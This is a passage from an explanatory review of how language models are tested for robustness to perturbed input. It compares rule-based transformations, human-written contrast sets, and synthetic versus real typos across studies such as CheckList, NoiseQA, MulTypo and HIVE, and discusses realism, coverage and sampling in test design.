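Gui and colleagues had native speakers rate about 50,000 original and altered texts from 1 to 5 for plausibility and grammar. In restaurant reviews, typos lowered the grammar rating from 3.89 to 3.17, while contractions such as "won't" left it almost unchanged. The raters didn't judge whether the original label still held, so good ratings don't establish validity. For example, changing "tasty burgers" to "terrible burgers" keeps the grammar intact but can make a positive label wrong.

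Gui and colleagues then ran more than 67,000 evaluations on 95 models and commercial systems. Almost all performed markedly worse on the transformed text, and BERT lost more than half of its accuracy on some transformations in aspect-based sentiment analysis, natural language inference and named entity recognition. They conclude that most of the models are almost unusable in real situations. Their evidence doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because many of the rules target known weaknesses and nobody measured how often users write such sentences.

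For *NL-Augmenter*, Dhole, Gangal and colleagues (2021) invited researchers to submit transformations as Python code in return for co-authorship. They collected 117 transformations, along with 23 filters that select existing items with a particular feature, such as a number. Each transformation comes with a list of the tasks and languages it suits, and keywords indicating, for example, whether it may alter the meaning.

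Dhole and colleagues ran a subset of the transformations on four models. Replacing letters with similar-looking ones cut a RoBERTa model's accuracy on natural language inference from 91% to 47%. On the same task, transformations of whole words lowered accuracy by an average of 4.4 points and transformations of characters by 31 points, but the 31-point figure comes from a single transformation.

Dhole and colleagues also compared rule-based transformations with ones that use a neural network, for instance to paraphrase. On the inference dataset, the rules lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average and the networks by 11.8, but the rules changed only 64% of the texts and the networks 93%. Dividing each drop by the share of texts changed gives about 12.7 points for both. By the same rough calculation, the rules did more damage than the networks on the other three datasets. They warn that the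 difference may reflect which transformations people chose to write as rules.

Their oddest finding is that transformations tagged as preserving meaning hurt model performance more than those tagged as possibly changing it. They suggest that models may rely on surface forms, or that contributors tagged inconsistently. The declared tasks also didn't predict which models a transformation would hurt. The tags help testers find candidate rules, but they can't replace checking the variants.

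### A re-test with later models

All of these scores come from models released before 2023, most of which were small. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, examined which of the older tests were still hard for models. They trained 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters on standard datasets and ran them on the published test sets.

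The 2018 stress tests had become much easier. Among models with at least 85% accuracy on ordinary data, the best scores on the different parts of those tests ranged from 76.8% to 90.6%. The gap to accuracy on ordinary data was 14.4 points on the hardest part and 0.9 points on the easiest. Sentiment classifiers no longer broke on their challenge sets.

Other test sets still exposed model errors. HANS, a set of inference pairs in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise, has three parts. The best model scored 98.9% on the part where the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words, but only about 70% on the other two. Those two include pairs such as "The judges heard the actors resigned" and "The judges heard the actors", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second.

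CheckList was even harder. Every model trained to detect duplicate questions scored above 89% on the ordinary test set, but the weakest got only 51% on the CheckList cases. On seven of the 53 tests, no model exceeded 60%. Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off, and on several tests accuracy fell by 10 points from one model size to the next.

Part of the weakness seems to come from the training data. When Gupta and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model on WANLI, a newer, higher-quality set of inference pairs, it no longer failed on any part of HANS. They tested no model larger than about 13 billion parameters, so their results are limited evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

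### Strengths and weaknesses of rules

A developer who learns that a model fails 90% of sentences with a negation at the end knows what to fix, whereas a 6% loss on random typos doesn't identify a specific weakness. Developers can also write rules that deliberately change the correct answer, which they can't do with random edits.

The main weakness of rules is that they find only the problems their writers thought of. The six stress tests cover causes that account for 57% of the errors in the 2018 sample. For about a quarter of the errors, the researchers couldn't find a cause, so they couldn't write a rule. In one of these errors, the model judged that "Jon decided to try a new approach" contradicts Jon's remark that they were going to try something different. The participants in the CheckList study who worked without the list never wrote a test for negation or the order of events. The Microsoft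 team proposed tests that the list's designers hadn't considered, such as ones for hashtags like "#ILoveYou".

Repetition is another problem. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska compared BERT's accuracy on their templates and on sentences other researchers collected by hand for the same phenomena.

| Phenomenon | Templates | Collected sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 79% | 86% |
| Mixed opinions | 70% | 60% |
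| Sarcasm | 85% | 71% |

A 14-point difference on sarcasm is large, though they regard the results as comparable. One of their sarcastic templates is a request, beginning "Please throw this", to throw a long film into the ocean. A model may recognise the hostile words without detecting any irony.

Models can also learn the pattern a rule produces. Naik and colleagues added to the training data a copy of every pair with "and false is not true" attached, and retrained a simple network. Its score on the negation test rose from 51% to 69%, close to its ordinary accuracy. When they replaced the phrase with "green is not red", the score fell to 49%, so the network had learned to ignore only the original phrase. Once a rule is public, a high score on it may show only that a model has learned its wording, so testers need to withhold some rules or wordings.

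Rules that rely on word lists or similarity of meaning can make test items invalid without anyone noticing. Gupta and colleagues examined TextFooler, an adversarial search that replaces important words with supposed synonyms. One of them labelled a sample of inference pairs by hand and judged 35% of TextFooler's variants too garbled or ambiguous to have a clear answer, compared with 17% for a method that edits letters.

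### Variants written by people

Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, argue for having people write the variants. Models can learn a rule's simple definition, and most rules make shallow edits that don't change the answer. A person can make a small edit that no number-changing rule would produce. For example, adding "from each" after "gives away 6" changes the answer to the pencil question from 30 to 18.

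One group of researchers expanded BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, each paired with a short passage that answers it. Crowdworkers saw a question, its passage and its answer, and changed up to four words of the question to flip the answer. Three other workers then answered each new question, with "cannot be inferred from the paragraph" as an option, and the researchers dropped any question without a clear majority. Further workers answered the remaining questions one at a time, to check that each made sense on its own. The process turned 4,000 questions into 17,000.

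A RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ lost 15% of its accuracy on questions that people had altered slightly. People found the new questions no harder than the old ones, which is good evidence that the drop came from a weakness in the model. The size of the drop is less certain, because the crowdworkers kept rewriting questions until a RoBERTa model had low confidence in the right answer. This skewed the dataset towards questions that are hard for this kind of model. Small edits written without testing them against a model might have caused a smaller drop.

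Gupta and colleagues found a similar weakness using *contrast sets*, groups of nearly identical questions with different answers, most of them written by experts. They tested Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model, on ten such datasets. It answered the original questions correctly much more often than it answered every question in a group correctly. Some of that gap is expected, since a model that is right 90% of the time on independent questions would get all the questions in a group of three right only 73% of the time.

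Human edits are moderately expensive. Khashabi and colleagues paid about $0.20 per altered question, compared with an estimated $0.60 for writing one from scratch, and an expert can produce a contrast set of about 1,000 examples in a week. Once written, a rule costs almost nothing per variant, and a tester can rerun it on a new dataset the same day. Human edits also aren't labeled with the weakness they test, so someone has to sort the failures by cause afterwards, as Naik and colleagues did before writing their first rule.

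## Random, keyboard-based and natural errors compared

Researchers can compare random and rule-based misspellings directly by putting random letters, imitated keyboard slips and real human mistakes into the same questions and measuring how much each lowers a model's score. If random letters lower the score much more than real mistakes do, a random test overstates how fragile the model is for its users.

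### Early comparisons with human errors

Belinkov and Bisk (2017) made an early comparison in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*. They altered the French, German and Czech text of TED talks before several systems translated it into English. They swapped two letters in every word of at least four letters, replaced one letter in every word with one from a neighbouring key, or scrambled all the letters in every word. For natural errors, they replaced each word with a misspelling from Wikipedia edits or language learners' writing, if they had one. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one.

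| Language and system | Unaltered | Human errors | Swapped letters | Neighbouring key | Scrambled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, letter-based | 42.5 | 17.4 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| German, letter-based | 34.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| German, word pieces | 34.2 | 10.7 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Czech, letter-based | 26.0 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 1.5 |

Human errors lowered scores the least in every row, but they affected only 40% to 51% of the words, while the neighbouring-key typos and the scrambling affected nearly all of them. It is therefore unclear from the scores whether human errors are easier for models to handle or just rarer.

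A training experiment gives better evidence that the errors differ in kind. Belinkov and Bisk retrained the letter-based French system on text with a keyboard typo in every word. Its score on such typos rose from 8.3 to 38.9, but its score on human errors stayed at about 17. Training on human errors instead raised that score to 36.0. In a sample of about 40 German errors, 34% followed the sound of the word, as in "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% left out a letter. A rule that only replaces letters with their keyboard neighbours cannot produce either kind of error.

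Wikipedia edits and learners' essays contain many spelling mistakes, which differ from typing slips. Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021) collected typing slips for *NoiseQA* by having three people retype 1,190 questions about Wikipedia passages. The typists could see the original question but not their own typing, so they couldn't correct their errors. About half of the retyped questions differed from the original by at least one character. For the synthetic version, a program gave each word a 25% chance of having one letter replaced by a neighbouring letter on the same keyboard row.

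The researchers tested four question-answering models and scored them with F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. The synthetic typos lowered the score by 11.1 points on average, and the retyped questions lowered it by 2.4. The synthetic typos therefore overstated the loss from real typing by a factor of more than four, although each one looked realistic on its own. Because they followed a keyboard rule, this result is not evidence against random letters in particular.

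Most of the gap probably comes from the difference in edit rate. The program corrupted about 25% of the words and the typists about 9%. If the drop in performance is proportional to the share of words corrupted, the synthetic typos would have lowered performance by about 4.0 points at the typists' rate. The difference in edit rate would then account for roughly 7 of the 8.7 points between the two results.

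The effect of typos also depends on which words contain them. BERT lost 11.7 points when Ravichander and colleagues put typos in all the nouns and adjectives, compared with 6.7 points when they put them in all the conjunctions, pronouns and articles.

The synthetic typos were still useful for comparing models. BERT and RoBERTa scored within 0.3 points of each other on the original questions. BERT lost 11.0 points on the synthetic typos and RoBERTa lost 7.5, while on the retyped questions BERT lost 2.8 and RoBERTa 1.1. All four models ranked in the same order on both sets. This is modest evidence that a synthetic test can identify the more robust model even when it gets the size of the loss wrong, since there were only four models and two were much weaker than the others.

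### How MulTypo imitates a typist

MulTypo draws a word, then a position in it, then one of four edits. Zhao and colleagues took the finer settings for the last two draws from studies of typists:

- The first letter of a word has a weight of 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, and the weights in between rise evenly. In "pencils", the final "s" has a 22% chance and the "e" 11%.
- Replacement, deletion and swapping each have a probability of 28.25%. Insertion has 15.25%, because keystroke logs show that typists make this error less often.
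- A replacement or inserted letter must come from the key immediately to the left or right, never from the row above or below.
- The two-handed rule for swaps allows "pencisl" but not "penclis", because the right hand types both "i" and "l".

If an edit isn't possible or would undo an earlier one, the program tries another.

These rules allow only 88 of the pencil question's 1,550 possible single-letter replacements.

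To check whether MulTypo's typos look human, Zhao and colleagues showed at least 15 people per language 30 sentences, half altered by MulTypo and half by the baseline without keyboard constraints. The participants marked each sentence as natural or unnatural. The table gives the average number of sentences they marked natural, out of 15 for each method.

| Language | MulTypo | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
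| English | 10.00 | 4.79 |
| Armenian | 10.20 | 4.87 |
| German | 8.93 | 5.27 |
| Hebrew | 9.93 | 7.60 |
| Tamil | 6.13 | 5.07 |
| Arabic | 6.00 | 6.60 |

MulTypo did significantly better in eleven of the twelve languages. In Arabic it did slightly worse, but the difference could be chance.

The ratings are weaker evidence of realism than they look. The instructions gave errors "influenced by the keyboard layout or adjacent keys" as examples of natural typos, which directed participants to the rule that separates MulTypo from the baseline. None of the sentences contained typos made by people, so the study doesn't show how natural the same participants would have found those. More than half of the participants for Armenian, Bengali and Georgian weren't fluent speakers. A third of the sentences had a typo rate of 70%, and participants in every language found sentences with more typos less natural,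 whichever program had produced them.

Zhao and colleagues then compared the two programs on the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, across five tasks and three typo rates. The model scored lower with the baseline's typos, but the difference was significant on only some tasks.

| Task | Significant at 10% | At 40% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | yes | yes | yes |
| Reading comprehension | yes | yes | yes |
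| Translation | no | no | yes |
| Academic exam questions | no | no | no |
| Natural language inference | no | no | no |

They suggest the model handles MulTypo's errors better because its training text contained similar ones. They also say the gap is largest when the model has to generate text, especially text that requires reasoning. That claim fits the results for arithmetic but not those for reading comprehension, where the model only picks one of four answers.

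### A neighbouring key against any letter

Hu and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with a toolkit called HIVE, which imitates six kinds of typing error. The table shows the average relative loss of accuracy for each.

| Error | Example | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a letter with any letter | penqils | 5.9% |
| Replace a letter with its neighbour | pencild | 5.0% |
| Swap two adjacent letters | pecnils | 2.8% |
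| Hit a neighbouring key as well | pencilsd | 2.1% |
| Repeat a letter | penncils | 1.4% |
| Miss a space | pencilsand | 0.9% |

Keyboard-based and random replacement differ only in where the new letter comes from. Letters from neighbouring keys lowered performance by 3.07 percentage points and arbitrary letters by 3.61. Hu and colleagues paired the results by model and random seed. Across the 25 pairs (five models, five seeds), the difference averaged 0.55 points, with a standard deviation of 1.15, and was significant at the 5% level.

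The test on 25 cells overstates the significance of this difference, because five seeds of one model aren't five independent models. The effect also varies by benchmark: on one of the three arithmetic benchmarks, errors using neighbouring letters lowered the score by 2.7 points, and those using arbitrary letters lowered it by 2.2. Even if the half-point advantage is real, it is too small to change anyone's view of a model.

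Hu and colleagues' tentative explanation is that the QWERTY layout separates letters that often occur together, so a slip to a neighbouring key produces a letter pair that is rare in English. Such a pair is less likely to resemble part of another word and mislead the model.

The other rows of the table show a much larger difference between the four mildest errors, which keep every original letter, and the two replacement errors, which each remove one. When Hu and colleagues increased the edits until they changed 15.7% of a question's characters, replacing letters lowered the score by 23.8 points, but swapping or repeating them lowered it by only 2.4.

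To explain this, they ran each model's tokenizer on the original and altered questions and counted how many of the original tokens remained. Across 18 operators, which also included imitations of speech and dictation software, the change in accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 with the share of surviving tokens but only −0.28 with the share of new tokens. A rewrite that compressed the question kept 52% of its tokens and lowered accuracy by 15.3 points, while dropping some articles and prepositions kept 94% and barely lowered accuracy.

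Token survival doesn't fully explain the drops in performance. Adding filler words such as "um" left 95% of the original tokens in place but still lowered performance by 2.6 points. Only six of the 18 operators imitate typing, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between much larger changes to the question and provides little evidence about the small gap between neighbouring and arbitrary letters.

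### A steeper curve when typos can hit numbers

Hu and colleagues found that accuracy stays flat until about 12% of the words contain an error. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found no such flat stretch. They altered 5% to 30% of the words, using swaps or neighbouring keys, and tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, neighbouring-key errors in 5% of the words lowered average accuracy from 69% to 62%, and errors in 30% of the words lowered it to 19%. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

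The next table gives the points lost at 10%, averaged over the four models.

| Benchmark | Unaltered accuracy | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 86% | 9 | 7 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 80% | 16 | 16 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 62% | 14 | 15 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 69% | 13 | 24 |

Swaps and slips did similar damage except on arithmetic, where swaps did nearly twice as much. The likely reason is that Zhu and colleagues, unlike Hu and colleagues, didn't protect numbers, so a swap could reverse the digits of a quantity. Zhu and colleagues checked 237 cases in which a model had answered the original arithmetic question correctly. When a swap affected a number, the model's answer became wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% when it affected only other words.

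Zhu and colleagues treat these errors as evidence of fragile reasoning, since a quantity appears only once and the model can't recover it from the rest of the text. No human reader could recover it either, so these variants are invalid and inflate the loss.

Numbers can't explain the losses of 14 to 16 points on PIQA and HellaSwag, which require little arithmetic. One possible cause is the amount of text altered. Hu and colleagues left the answer options and instructions intact, whereas Zhu and colleagues describe altering a share of the words in the prompt.

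The losses on arithmetic also varied widely within the later study. Llama 3.1 8B lost 18 points on GSM8K when neighbouring-key errors affected 10% of the words. It lost 5 points in a separate run with 500 questions at the same rate, and 38 in another with 100 questions. There is good evidence that these errors lower accuracy, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

The two studies also found different effects of reasoning. When Hu and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason before answering 164 arithmetic problems, the loss from arbitrary letters fell from 7.3 points to zero, and the loss from neighbouring keys fell from 6.8 to 1.8. Zhu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced, on 100 questions from each benchmark. Neighbouring-key errors lowered its scores by an average of 9 points without reasoning and 15 with it. On HellaSwag alone, the loss grew from 6 points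 to 23. The question sets are too small and the models too different for either result to show how reasoning affects typo robustness in general.

### What a typo does inside the model

A character error can change a model's internal computation more than is visible in its answer. *How Perturbations Propagate* tested four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and two small Qwen2.5 models on 300 Wikipedia passages. It replaced a share of the characters with random ones or with those on neighbouring keys, and measured how much the model's continuation changed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The table shows the results for the smallest GPT-2.

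| Characters altered | Random characters | Neighbouring keys |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.85 |

Random characters did more damage at every rate, but the difference was small compared with the effect of any typos at all. Altering 5% of the characters changed about half of the continuation. At that rate, about 30% of seven-letter words contain an error. The random characters included digits, capitals and punctuation marks, which makes them stranger than random lower-case letters.

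The researchers next compared the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Of six kinds of alteration, random characters and keyboard typos left the hidden states least similar to those for the clean text. Shuffling the tokens in part of a passage left them fairly similar. The comparison is somewhat biased against the typos, because a misspelled word often splits into more tokens. The extra tokens shift everything after the word, so the method compares the hidden states of different words.

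Random and keyboard errors affected GPT-2's *attention heads*, the parts of a model that select which earlier tokens to draw on, in almost the same way, differing mainly in strength on the measures used. The researchers scored each of the model's 144 heads on how strongly it continues repeated sequences, then checked whether the high scorers spread their attention more widely when the text contained errors. The correlation was 0.27 for random characters and 0.31 for keyboard typos, compared with 0.61 for shuffled tokens. For heads that mostly look at the previous token, the correlation was −0.22 for both kinds of letter error and −0.67 for shuffling. The researchers tested only this one small model and give no margin of error.

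Zhu and colleagues found that the fragments of misspelled words receive a disproportionate share of attention in larger models. When swaps affected 30% of the words, the fragments received 53% of the attention in Qwen3.5-9B. To test whether this causes the wrong answers, they copied parts of the computation on the clean question into the computation on the misspelled one, using 100 arithmetic problems per model with swaps in 10% of the words.

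- Copying only the attention pattern made accuracy significantly worse in three of the four models, because the model then concentrated on the right places but found the wrong tokens there.
- Copying only the clean tokens' representations helped significantly in one model.
- Copying both recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models. The fourth showed no significant recovery.

The wrong tokens and the misplaced attention therefore harm performance together. But the numbers in these problems were not protected from errors, so copying the clean tokens also restored the original quantities, and some of the recovery comes from giving the model the right question.

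Broken tokens don't always cause wrong answers. In a test on Llama 3.3 70B, Zhu and colleagues imitated the letter confusions that scanning software makes. These errors broke up more tokens than swaps did. But they lowered accuracy on 100 arithmetic problems only from 95% to 91%, while swaps lowered it to 79%. The researchers suggest that scanning errors produce pieces the model saw often in training. Part of the difference may again come from swapped digits.

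### Edit rate against kind of error

These results might suggest that random errors overstate a model's fragility to real typing, and that the edit rate matters more than the kind of error. In another experiment relevant to both conclusions, Zhao and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in four languages with baseline typos, MulTypo's typos and real edits from Wikipedia's history, all at the same three rates. The table shows the scores on three of the five tasks.

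| Task | Source of errors | 10% of words | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Baseline | 46.9 | 26.0 | 12.0 |
| | Wikipedia edits | 53.3 | 36.2 | 16.4 |
| | MulTypo | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading comprehension | Baseline | 74.8 | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| | Wikipedia edits | 73.1 | 63.6 | 52.7 |
| | MulTypo | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| Translation | Baseline | 35.5 | 30.2 | 24.2 |
| | Wikipedia edits | 35.2 | 28.1 | 22.5 |
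| | MulTypo | 35.4 | 31.4 | 29.7 |

In Zhao and colleagues' results, MulTypo did the least damage in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and rate, and fell between the baseline and the Wikipedia edits in only 2. These results don't support their conclusion that the damage from MulTypo generally lies between the other two, which they take as support for its realism. The Wikipedia edits did more harm than the baseline in 7 of the 15 combinations.

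On this evidence, tests with random errors don't reliably overstate the harm from human errors, and tests with keyboard-based errors can understate it. The Wikipedia edits are an imperfect standard because some replace a word with one of a different meaning, which can make the question unanswerable, and because people edit an encyclopedia more carefully than they type to a chatbot.

The large gaps on arithmetic may also have little to do with keyboards. MulTypo never changes numbers. If the baseline or the Wikipedia edits changed number words, that alone would lower the arithmetic scores.

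There is stronger evidence that the edit rate affects performance, at least compared with the choice between two sources of new letters. In reading comprehension, raising MulTypo's rate from 10% to 70% lowered scores by 14.7 points, while using the baseline at 10% instead of MulTypo lowered them by 1.8. Similarly, Hu and colleagues found that drawing letters from anywhere instead of from neighbouring keys lowered scores by about half a point, while putting an error in every word lowered them by 30 to 40 points on GSM8K.

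The type of error matters much more when it determines whether the original letters are kept. At the same share of altered characters, Hu and colleagues measured a tenfold difference between replacing letters and swapping or repeating them. Two typo tests with the same edit rate can therefore give very different results if one mostly replaces letters and the other mostly swaps them, even if both follow the keyboard layout.

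## Choosing between realism and coverage

Testers usually decide which kinds of edit to include, and how many variants of each to make, based on realism and coverage. Both words have several meanings, and a test can have one kind of realism or coverage without the others.

| Sense | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Realism as plausibility | A reader would believe that a person wrote each variant |
| Realism as frequency | Each kind of edit is as common in the test as in users' text |
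| Coverage of phenomena | Every kind of language on the tester's list appears, such as typos, negation or changed numbers |
| Coverage of edits | Within one kind, the variants sample the whole range of places and letters |
| Coverage of combinations | Edits that can occur together do occur together in some variants |

Realistic typos need both a plausible form and a plausible frequency, and a program can easily get one right without the other. It can make plausible typos far too often, or match the 9% error rate of the NoiseQA typists with unlikely misspellings like "penqils".

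Realism also conflicts with coverage when it means matching how often each error occurs in real text. Some errors are much more common than others, so a test that copies their proportions contains few examples of the rare ones. But adding a common error that the test had left out improves both realism and coverage.

### Realism measured against real errors

Korean groups its letters, called *jamo*, into syllable blocks. A typo can turn one block into another valid one or break it into loose letters. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, wrote operators for five kinds of error and applied them to 35,030 multiple-choice exam questions, leaving the answer options unchanged. To check the operators against real mistakes, they mapped the five kinds onto 729,755 annotated errors from Korean keyboard and voice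 input. The five kinds accounted for 96.2% of all these errors and 99.1% of the keyboard errors.

This is good evidence that the list leaves out few common errors, but weaker evidence about rare ones, because the collection is described as one of high-frequency errors. The test also doesn't match real error frequencies, since Lee and Lee made equal numbers of variants for each kind of error. The table compares how common each kind is among real keyboard errors with how much accuracy EXAONE-7.8B, a Korean-English model, lost to it, averaged over five edit rates from 5% to 25%.

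| Error | Share of real keyboard errors | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring letter typed instead | 39.5% | 3.5 |
| Final consonant of a syllable missing | 19.6% | 3.9 |
| Letter repeated | 12.9% | 1.9 |
| Space missing | 43.5% | 0.3 |
| Letters of a syllable swapped | 3.9% | 5.8 |

The most common error did almost no harm, and the rarest did the most. A plain average of the five losses is 3.1 points. To take frequency into account, a tester multiplies each loss d by the share w of its error, adds the results and divides by the sum of the shares:

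weighted loss = Σ(w × d) / Σw

The division is necessary because some errors have more than one label, so the shares add up to 119.4%. The weighted loss is 2.3 points, a quarter lower than the plain average. The same calculation lowers the losses of the other three models in the main experiment by 15% to 19%, and the four models keep the same order. Weighting therefore affects the estimate of how much typos matter to users more than the comparison between models.

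The 2.3 points still only approximate what users would experience, because each variant contains one kind of error, whereas real messages mix them. The edit rates were also chosen rather than measured, and the rate for missing spaces is a share of the spaces, not of the syllables.

Lee and Lee chose which syllables to alter at random, so they rebuilt the whole test with two more random seeds to see whether the choice mattered. Average accuracy moved by at most 0.07 points, and the largest spread in any single condition was 0.57 points. Random placement within a fixed kind of error therefore makes little difference in a test of this size, though a test with a few hundred questions would vary more.

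### Realistic rates and documented failures

Realistic edit rates are harder to establish than realistic kinds of error. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), a study of how noisy text affects LLM judges, cites earlier findings that about a quarter of the words in text messages have nonstandard spellings. It treats an intensity of about 0.3 as closest to real user text. It also cites a count in which about a quarter of the words on Twitter were missing from a dictionary, but so were 17% of the words in edited English, presumably largely names and technical terms. Many of the nonstandard spellings in text messages are probably deliberate, such as "u" for "you". A rate near 25% could be reasonable for a test of a phone chat service if the test includes such shortenings, while a test of typing slips at a desk should stay closer to the typists' 9%.

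For AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) describes choosing its types of noise from large logs of conversations between users and agents. The researchers looked for problems that were both common and damaging, such as ambiguous instructions and irrelevant information. They then used an adversarial generator to write difficult examples of each type, so the types are realistic but the examples are harder than usual.

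*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan et al., 2026) ties each of its 22 perturbations to a verified bug report or a peer-reviewed study, which shows that a problem has happened but not how often. Six of the perturbations always make the agent's first tool call fail, for example with a timeout, to isolate the effect. Typos and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5%, while failed tool calls lowered it by roughly 30% and misleading tool descriptions by roughly 40%, so a test made only of realistic typos would have missed the largest weaknesses.

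### Coverage by catalogue

Testers can cover many phenomena by working through a published list of operators. Tran's *perturber*, an IBM tool, has 68 operators in 11 families. Some families imitate what users do, such as dropping apostrophes, doubling spaces or writing dates in another format. Others change the order of fields in structured data or add blank lines around a question. One operator returns the text unchanged, as a control.

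A shared catalogue makes studies comparable because the same operator with the same settings makes the same kind of edit in each one.

The catalogue also marks an operator as in scope for a robustness test if a real user could have made the change naturally and the change keeps the text's meaning. Eight operators fail this check, including ones that hide instructions in invisible characters. An operator that replaces Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones passes because the text looks the same to a reader, although someone writing in English would hardly ever do that by accident. The check is closer to measuring how plausible a change is than how often it occurs, so a tester who wants to imitate ordinary users has to narrow the list further.

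The number of operators in a family is also a poor guide to its importance. The catalogue has 15 operators for words and three for padding, such as extra spaces at the start. A plain average over all operators would give word edits five times the weight of padding, only because Tran wrote more word operators.

Each call to *perturber* takes a seed, which defaults to zero. The program resets its random-number generator before every edit, so operators that don't call a language model give reproducible output. With the default seed, however, an operator that decides word by word can make the same series of draws for every question and keep selecting, for example, the third and eleventh words. A tester can avoid this by deriving the seed from the question's identifier, as Hu and colleagues did.

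### Why testing every combination is too expensive

Users often make several kinds of error in one message. A set of 68 operators has 68 × 67 = 4,556 ordered pairs of different operators, so applying every pair to 1,000 questions would produce more than 4.5 million variants to run on each model. Ordered triples would number 300,696 and produce about 300 million variants.

The order of edits matters because each edit is applied to the result of the one before. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then removing the space gives "HelloWorld", but removing the space first gives "Helloworld". *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that the order of two edits can also change how much accuracy a model loses.

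Software testers have a standard way to reduce the number of combinations, which *TestifAI* (2026) describes. A *covering array* is a small set of tests in which every setting of any two factors occurs together at least once. With three operators that are each on or off, there are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Typo | Missing apostrophe | Double space |
|---|---|---|---|
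| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations: both operators off, both on, and each one on alone. The method assumes that most failures are caused by only one or two operators, so it can miss a failure that occurs only when all three are on. It also doesn't test the order in which the operators are applied.

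The reduction in tests grows quickly with more factors. Ten tests can cover every pair among 68 on/off operators, but most of those tests would apply 30 or more operators to the same question, making it unreadable. If the tester allows at most two edits per variant, each variant covers at most one pair, so covering every pair takes 2,278 variants per question, even ignoring order. Realism and coverage conflict most sharply here. The practical solution is to test pairs of broad categories instead of pairs of operators, and to choose the pairs that occur together in users' text.

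### Coverage by sampling

When a kind of edit has too many versions to test them all, a tester can draw some at random. The calculation behind the 459 passes mentioned earlier also gives the number of variants needed to reveal a failure. If a share p of the operator's possible variants would make the model fail, n independent variants all miss the problem with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this must be no more than 0.05:

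(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Share of variants that cause a failure | Variants needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For small shares, the answer is close to 3 divided by p.

The formula holds only for the distribution that the tester samples. In the Korean data, about 4% of keyboard errors swap the letters of a syllable. If a model fails on a quarter of these swaps and on nothing else, a tester who draws errors in their real proportions will see failures on 1% of the variants and so needs 299 of them. Drawing equally from the five kinds of error raises the failure rate to 5% and lowers the number of variants needed to 59. Drawing only swaps raises the rate to 25%, and 11 variants are enough.

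A tester who wants to find faults should sample heavily from rare kinds of edit, but the failure rate in that sample will overstate the rate users see unless the tester weights the results. A larger sample doesn't help test a kind of edit the operator never produces. A typo generator that edits only letters will never add a negation, so 299 passes on its variants are no evidence of how the model handles an added negation.

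### Two kinds of edit at once

*Individual and Combined Effects*, which used the 0.7 typo setting described earlier as a stress test, compares the effects of edits made separately and together. The researchers used rules to imitate the English of beginners with different first languages, for instance by leaving out articles or changing the word order, and added typos with MulTypo. Each question appeared unaltered, in the second-language style, with typos, and with both changes.

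To compare the combined loss with the separate ones, *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* defines an *interaction score*:

δ = (loss from style + loss from typos) − loss from both

If δ is zero, the combined loss equals the sum of the separate losses. A positive δ means the combination does less damage than that sum, and a negative δ means it does more. The table shows the calculation for one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on school arithmetic with the Arabic-style rules and a typo rate of 0.7.

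| Form of the question | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.8% | – |
| Style only | 71.7% | 25.1 |
| Typos only | 91.0% | 5.8 |
| Both | 64.6% | 32.2 |

The score is (25.1 + 5.8) − 32.2 = −1.3, so the combination lowered accuracy by slightly more than the two separate drops added together. Another reasonable baseline assumes that typos cause the model to lose the same proportion of correct answers in every style. Accuracy with both changes would then be 71.7 × 91.0 / 96.8 = 67.4%, and the observed 64.6% is 2.8 points lower.

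The arithmetic results contain 96 such cases, from four models, eight first languages and three typo rates. Their interaction scores average +0.1 points and range from −3.1 to +4.0, so the separate tests predict the combined loss quite well. At the highest typo rate, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost more than the sum of the separate losses in 15 of 16 cases, while the much smaller and weaker Llama 3 8B lost less than the sum in all eight. Llama may have had fewer correct answers left to lose.

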